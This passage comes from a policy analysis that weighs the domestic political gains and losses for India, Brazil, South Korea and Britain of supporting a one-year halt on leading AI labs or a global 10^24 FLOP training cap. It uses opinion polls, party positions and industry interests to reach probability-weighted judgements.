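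| What to check | Sign of support | Sign of opposition | Sign of indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people care? | AI or automation comes up in open-ended questions, mostly among people who want limits | It comes up mostly among people who fear missing out | AI appears only when the pollster lists it |
| Do people notice? | Newspapers and campaigners press the government to back a limit | Opponents attack the government for considering one | Only specialists report the issue |
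| What interest do they connect with it? | Their jobs or safety | Their incomes or the country's rank | None, because it seems to concern foreign laboratories |
| Can they reward or punish? | An election or ratification vote is near, and undecided voters favour a limit | The same, but undecided voters dislike it | Elections are distant or not competitive |
| What do parties say? | Government and opposition agree on a limit | The opposition campaigns against one | No party has taken a position |
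| Does support survive counterarguments? | It stays above half when people hear about lost growth and rivals | It falls well below half | Many people have no opinion before or after |
| What do organised interests want? | Unions and the main ministries favour a limit, and companies are divided | Large investors and the digital ministry are against it | Nobody has lobbied |

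## Working the method through for India, Brazil, South Korea and Britain

These four countries differ on almost every line of the checklist, so a fair comparison puts the same two proposals to each government. The first is a one-year halt for only the leading companies, which are American and Chinese. The second is an equal cap for everyone at 10^24 FLOP, the level Scher and colleagues propose.

A government gains at home if backing a proposal wins it more support than it loses, counting both voters and the organised groups it relies on. Nobody can calculate this, so each judgement comes with a rough probability of being right, where 50% is no better than chance.

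Of the four countries, only Britain has a national poll on stopping advanced AI. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), the survey for Google, interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of them, so a pollster could easily ask all four publics about a pause. For now the comparison rests on feelings and trust:

| Measure | India | Brazil | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited by AI products (Ipsos 2026) | 79% | 52% | 74% | 29% |
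| Mainly excited (Pew 2025) | 16% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Equally concerned and excited (Pew 2025) | 39% | 37% | 61% | 46% |
| Mainly concerned (Pew 2025) | 19% | 48% | 16% | 39% |
| None of the three answers (Pew 2025) | 26% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Have heard a lot about AI (Pew 2025) | 14% | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew 2025) | 89% | 36% | 55% | 57% |

The Pew and Ipsos results for India and Brazil are closer than they appear. Among people who gave Pew an answer, 74% of Indians and 49% of Brazilians were at least as excited as concerned, within five points of the Ipsos figures. In South Korea the share was 84%, ten points above the Ipsos figure.

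In Britain the method gives 60%, about twice the Ipsos figure, and using Ipsos's 2025 result would still leave a gap of more than 20 points. Many Britons who choose Pew's middle answer evidently feel little excitement, so an adviser should read that group as leaning towards worry. The match in India and Brazil may be partly luck, since people who are mainly concerned about AI can also tell Ipsos that it excites them.

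### India

In September 2026, reporters asked India's IT ministry whether the country was thinking of slowing its AI work. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that, according to unnamed ministry sources, India has no reason to pause its research because it is not at the frontier. "The issue is coming up with frontier models," they said, adding that India's main aim had always been applications and models that work for its own people.

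This rules out slowing Indian research, but not a halt that binds only American and Chinese companies. If the danger lies in frontier models, as the sources believe, India could ask others to stop without slowing its own laboratories. But the sources promised only to tighten the rules for reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their tasks. Indian law already treats these as cyber incidents.

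The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 included "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. India shifted the focus to access, development and investment. Dozens of governments endorsed the closing declaration, which contained voluntary commitments and no limit on frontier development.

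The government has since moved on regulation, though not on a pause. After Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with American officials. He said they had assured India that access would not end "once it is provided" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). Taken literally, that covers models India can already use, but not the next generation, which a halt would delay. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) describes a plan for AI infrastructure under domestic control, meant to soften the effect of any later ban.

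On October 8 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’: Ashwini Vaishnaw says AI must be regulated*, 2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, with deepfakes as a main subject. It had not appeared by early December, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the ministry blamed progress in the most advanced models. So advances in frontier models do affect Indian policy, even though Vaishnaw's stated goal in November was to make India the world's capital of AI applications (Rediff, *Union Minister Vaishnaw*, 2026).

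Party politics gives him little reason to change. The opposition has attacked the government for building too little AI. Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house, dismissed the February summit as a disorganised show with Chinese products on display. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party lost its own majority in 2024 and relies on allies, including the Telugu Desam Party. That party governs Andhra Pradesh, where Google has promised a $15 billion data centre.

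Reliance and Adani, two of India's largest conglomerates, each announced plans at the summit worth about $100 billion. Much of the business press takes the same side. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) argues that India should build computing power, models and safeguards while others debate a slowdown. MK, who wants India to call for a verifiable pause, argues that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption, but no large party has taken up the idea.

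The Indian public showed only a weak preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) reports that 65% expect AI to improve the national economy, while 58% think it could replace them at work within five years. Ipsos' sample is richer and more urban than the country as a whole, but this bias matters less here than in an estimate of national opinion, because such people are the most likely to notice a foreign-policy decision about AI.

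A leaders-only halt would probably (about 70%) make no measurable difference to the government's standing. It would not burden Indian developers, and parties will fight the next big contest, the Uttar Pradesh state election due in early 2027, mostly over jobs, caste and welfare. The larger risk is abroad, because India would be asking Washington to restrain the companies whose models India has just been promised.

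An equal cap would probably hurt the government (75%). The state has bought access to more than 38,000 AI chips for Indian researchers and start-ups, and the treaty would put large clusters of them under international monitoring. The opposition could then combine the lock-in argument with the old grievance about the nuclear treaty. Because 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI, the government could persuade many of them that a cap was necessary, but it would have to argue against its own policy.

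Job losses in software services are the development most likely to change both judgements. The industry employs more than five million people, and its largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. If much larger cuts followed, a party could win votes by promising to slow AI. Even then, voters might want limits on the use of AI in offices more than a halt to its development in California.

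### Brazil

Brazilian politicians have argued about AI for years, mostly without mentioning frontier models. Their debate is about a bill that the Senate passed in December 2024. It ranks uses of AI by risk, bans a few, such as social scoring by the state, and sets requirements for systems used in decisions like hiring. Companies would have to pay for copyrighted works used in training, and fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's Brazilian turnover. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk would have extra duties to test for and reduce that risk, but the Senate's text does not limit the size of models that anyone may train.

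The groups that fought over the bill would also fight over a cap. Musicians and writers campaigned for the copyright payments, while the National Confederation of Industry and technology companies wanted lighter duties. Right-wing senators, who said they were defending free speech, got social media recommendation algorithms taken off the high-risk list. At the end of 2025 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, postponed its vote to 2026. A government that added a cap would have to persuade the right that the cap was not another attempt to control the internet.

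Since 2025, President Lula's main complaint about AI has been about who owns it. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he said the technology should not be a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires, and the leaders called for AI to be governed under the United Nations. At home, his government wants more AI. Its 23-billion-real national plan includes a supercomputer, and in September Lula issued a measure offering tax relief for data centres.

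A leaders-only halt fits the first of these positions and does not affect the second. An equal cap fits neither very well, because under it Brazil would be accepting foreign monitoring of computers it is trying to attract.

Opinion in Brazil is more favourable to restraint than in India. Concern about AI is more common and still rising, and Brazilians showed a clearer preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

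Poushter and colleagues found that 30% of Brazilians had heard nothing about AI, and that only 13% of people aged 50 and over had heard a lot, compared with 34% of adults under 35. Concern based on so little information could grow or shrink quickly during a campaign.

In Brazil, distrust of regulators is a larger obstacle to a cap than enthusiasm for AI. So few Brazilians trust their own country or the United States to regulate AI that many could agree AI is dangerous and still doubt that Brazilian officials or American inspectors would enforce a cap fairly. Supporting a halt that other countries impose on their own companies would require less trust in the Brazilian state.

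Brazilians have pressed for digital rules when they could see the harm. In August 2025 an influencer known as Felca published a video about the sexual exploitation of children online. Within weeks Congress passed a child-protection bill for digital services that had been pending for years, and Lula signed it in September. Supporters of a limit on training runs would have no comparable victims to show the public unless an AI agent did serious damage inside Brazil.

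Brazilian politicians also risk less by annoying the United States than politicians in most countries do. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complained about the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro and the treatment of American social-media companies. Lula's approval recovered modestly in polls that summer. A call for American AI companies to stop could draw on the same resentment of American pressure, though Brazil's large agricultural exporters would want to know what it might cost them.

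Backing a leaders-only halt would probably bring Brazil's president a small political gain (60%). It would suit a worried public, leave Brazilian developers unaffected and let the president speak for countries outside the AI race. The gain would be small because Brazil's next presidential election after October 2026 is in 2030, when most people will have forgotten a vote in the UN General Assembly.

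An equal cap would probably bring a small loss (55%). Universities, data-centre investors and the industry confederation would all have specific complaints, and the people who might welcome it are unorganised and have little confidence in the state. Because this estimate is so close to even, a single good poll should outweigh it. A guaranteed share of models or computing power could also reverse it, because the government could then point to a benefit in return for the monitoring. The main threat to the gain from a halt would be tariffs tied explicitly to Brazil's position on AI, because a symbolic position would then lead to job losses.

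### South Korea

President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. He promised 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment. His government then chose five teams, including LG, SK Telecom and the internet company Naver, to compete to build a national AI model, and eliminated two of the five in January 2026. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and Korean companies. The main conservative candidate in the 2025 election also promised heavy investment in AI, so no large party is ready to argue for slowing down.

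South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1 and took effect in January 2026. Companies must label generated content, arrange human oversight of "high-impact" systems such as those used in medicine or lending, and manage the risks of very large models. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government gave companies a grace period of at least a year. Start-ups still complained that the duties were vague.

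The act's risk-management duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. By a rough calculation, the national models are in the range the treaty would ban. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) processed. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

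That is nearly twice the cap. SK Telecom's entry in the contest has 519 billion parameters in total, although models of this type use only a small fraction of them for each token. An equal cap would probably end the contest, or limit it to models that can't compete abroad.

Lee has publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI. Chairing a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, he borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners. He called for international rules and cooperation, but his domestic programme has been to accelerate AI.

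Koreans appear relaxed about AI products in all the surveys, but the figures are less conclusive than they look. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people there, half as many as in the other three countries, so its 74% figure would have a margin of error of about four points even if the sample were random. In Pew's survey, 61% of Koreans gave the middle answer, the largest share in any of the 25 countries.

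Awareness also varies by age. Poushter and colleagues found that 52% of Koreans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The older group makes up about half the electorate, and most of its members do not yet have a view on AI that a government could rely on.

Fear of job losses could change this. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor said it would not let any humanoid robots into the company's factories without an agreement. Lee answered that nobody can dodge a giant cart that is already rolling. According to Stanford HAI, employees in South Korea, Japan and Portugal report the least support from their employers for learning about AI, which may make AI seem more threatening. But a union that wins an agreement on robots doesn't need Californian labs to halt their work,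 so the link between job fears and support for frontier limits is weak.

South Korea has conflicting interests in a leaders-only halt. If the Americans and Chinese stopped, Korean developers would be among the best placed to catch up, and the country would be much closer to a place in the top three. But South Korea also sells the memory chips used in the AI race, and semiconductors brought in about a quarter of its export revenue in 2025. About 14 million Koreans own shares, many of them in Samsung or SK Hynix, and a halt could hurt them before any Korean model caught up. Existing models would keep running and would still need memory, so the damage might be smaller than investors feared, but governments get blamed as soon as the market falls.

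Backing such a halt would probably hurt the government a little politically (55%, barely better than a guess). An equal cap would hurt it much more, and this is the firmest of the eight judgements (85%). The government would be abandoning its central economic promise, both main parties would have grounds to attack it, and the public is not worried enough about AI to offset the damage. Evidence that chip orders would hold up during a halt would reverse the first judgement. Probably only a serious accident with a Korean system would change the second.

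### Britain

In Britain, 60% backed a ban on AI smarter than humans in the poll for the campaign group ControlAI, and 78% chose regulation over free development in YouGov's later survey. A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in March 2025, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. The ControlAI poll is the weakest evidence because a campaigner chose the question, but the other two surveys, from organisations not campaigning for a ban, point the same way.

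The mood has also worsened. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 38% of Britons see more benefits than drawbacks, down from 46% in 2023, and that 62% are nervous about AI products, against an average of 50% across the 32 countries. Only 18% expect AI to improve the national economy, and 56% expect it to make the job market worse. These figures weaken the best argument against a limit, because a warning about lost growth worries people less when few of them expect the growth.

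British workers are less worried about their own jobs. Ipsos found that 22% expect AI to replace them within five years, compared with 58% in India. In Britain, 45% say AI tools have saved them time in the past year, and a halt would leave those tools in place. Britons fear for the country more than for their own pay, which may explain how support for strict rules can be so wide and yet change so few votes.

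AI has drawn more attention in Parliament than among voters. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. Goldsmith wanted Britain to lead efforts toward an international agreement against superintelligence. Separately, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes reintroduced a bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, though backbench bills from the Lords rarely become law.

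Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, roughly the companies a leaders-only halt would cover. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. When the parliamentarians made their call, the technology department replied that existing rules already cover AI.

Ministers had meanwhile put growth first. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. The next month Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In September 2025 American technology companies promised about £31 billion of investment as the two governments signed a technology agreement. Washington suspended the agreement three months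 later in a wider trade dispute, which gave ministers reason to think it might retaliate if Britain campaigned against American AI companies.

A halt on the leading AI companies would bind Google DeepMind in London, so Britain has a direct stake that Brazil and India lack. The opposition could point to well-paid research jobs and ask why a country with weak growth was stopping work in its best-known laboratory. The staff would still have plenty to do on safety and existing models, and because Google is American, a British minister could present the rule as one for large foreign companies.

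A leaders-only halt would probably help the government at home (70%), though only slightly. It would keep a manifesto promise in spirit, satisfy a worried public and please members of several parties. But AI competes for voters' attention with immigration, health care and living costs, and no general election is due until 2029. The people most likely to change their vote may be the few who follow the subject closely, some of whom work in the industry.

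The case for an equal cap is weaker. Its supporters could cite the same polls, since a ban on AI smarter than humans would presumably apply to everyone. But the cap would also restrict universities. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, which under the treaty would have to run in a monitored facility, and researchers there could not train anything above the limit. The technology and business ministries would defend their own growth plan against the foreign office. The government might still gain slightly more than it lost (55%), because scientists are a small group and the public has little faith in the promised gains.

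An American threat to trade or investment could reverse both British judgements, because YouGov's question about annoying Trump did not specify any consequences. If car exports or a promised data centre were at stake, the debate would shift to jobs in particular towns, and members of parliament who had signed a letter about superintelligence might find it harder to vote for a limit.

The judgements differ more between the two designs than the excitement figures would lead an adviser to expect:

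| Country | Leaders-only halt | Equal cap | Fact most likely to overturn the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No real effect (70%) | Loss (75%) | Mass redundancies in software services that a major party blames on AI |
| Brazil | Small gain (60%) | Small loss (55%) | American tariffs tied to Brazil's position on AI, or a guaranteed share of models and computing power under a cap |
| South Korea | Small loss (55%) | Large loss (85%) | Firm evidence that memory-chip orders would hold up during a halt |
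| Britain | Small gain (70%) | Very small gain (55%) | An American threat to trade or investment that puts named jobs at risk |
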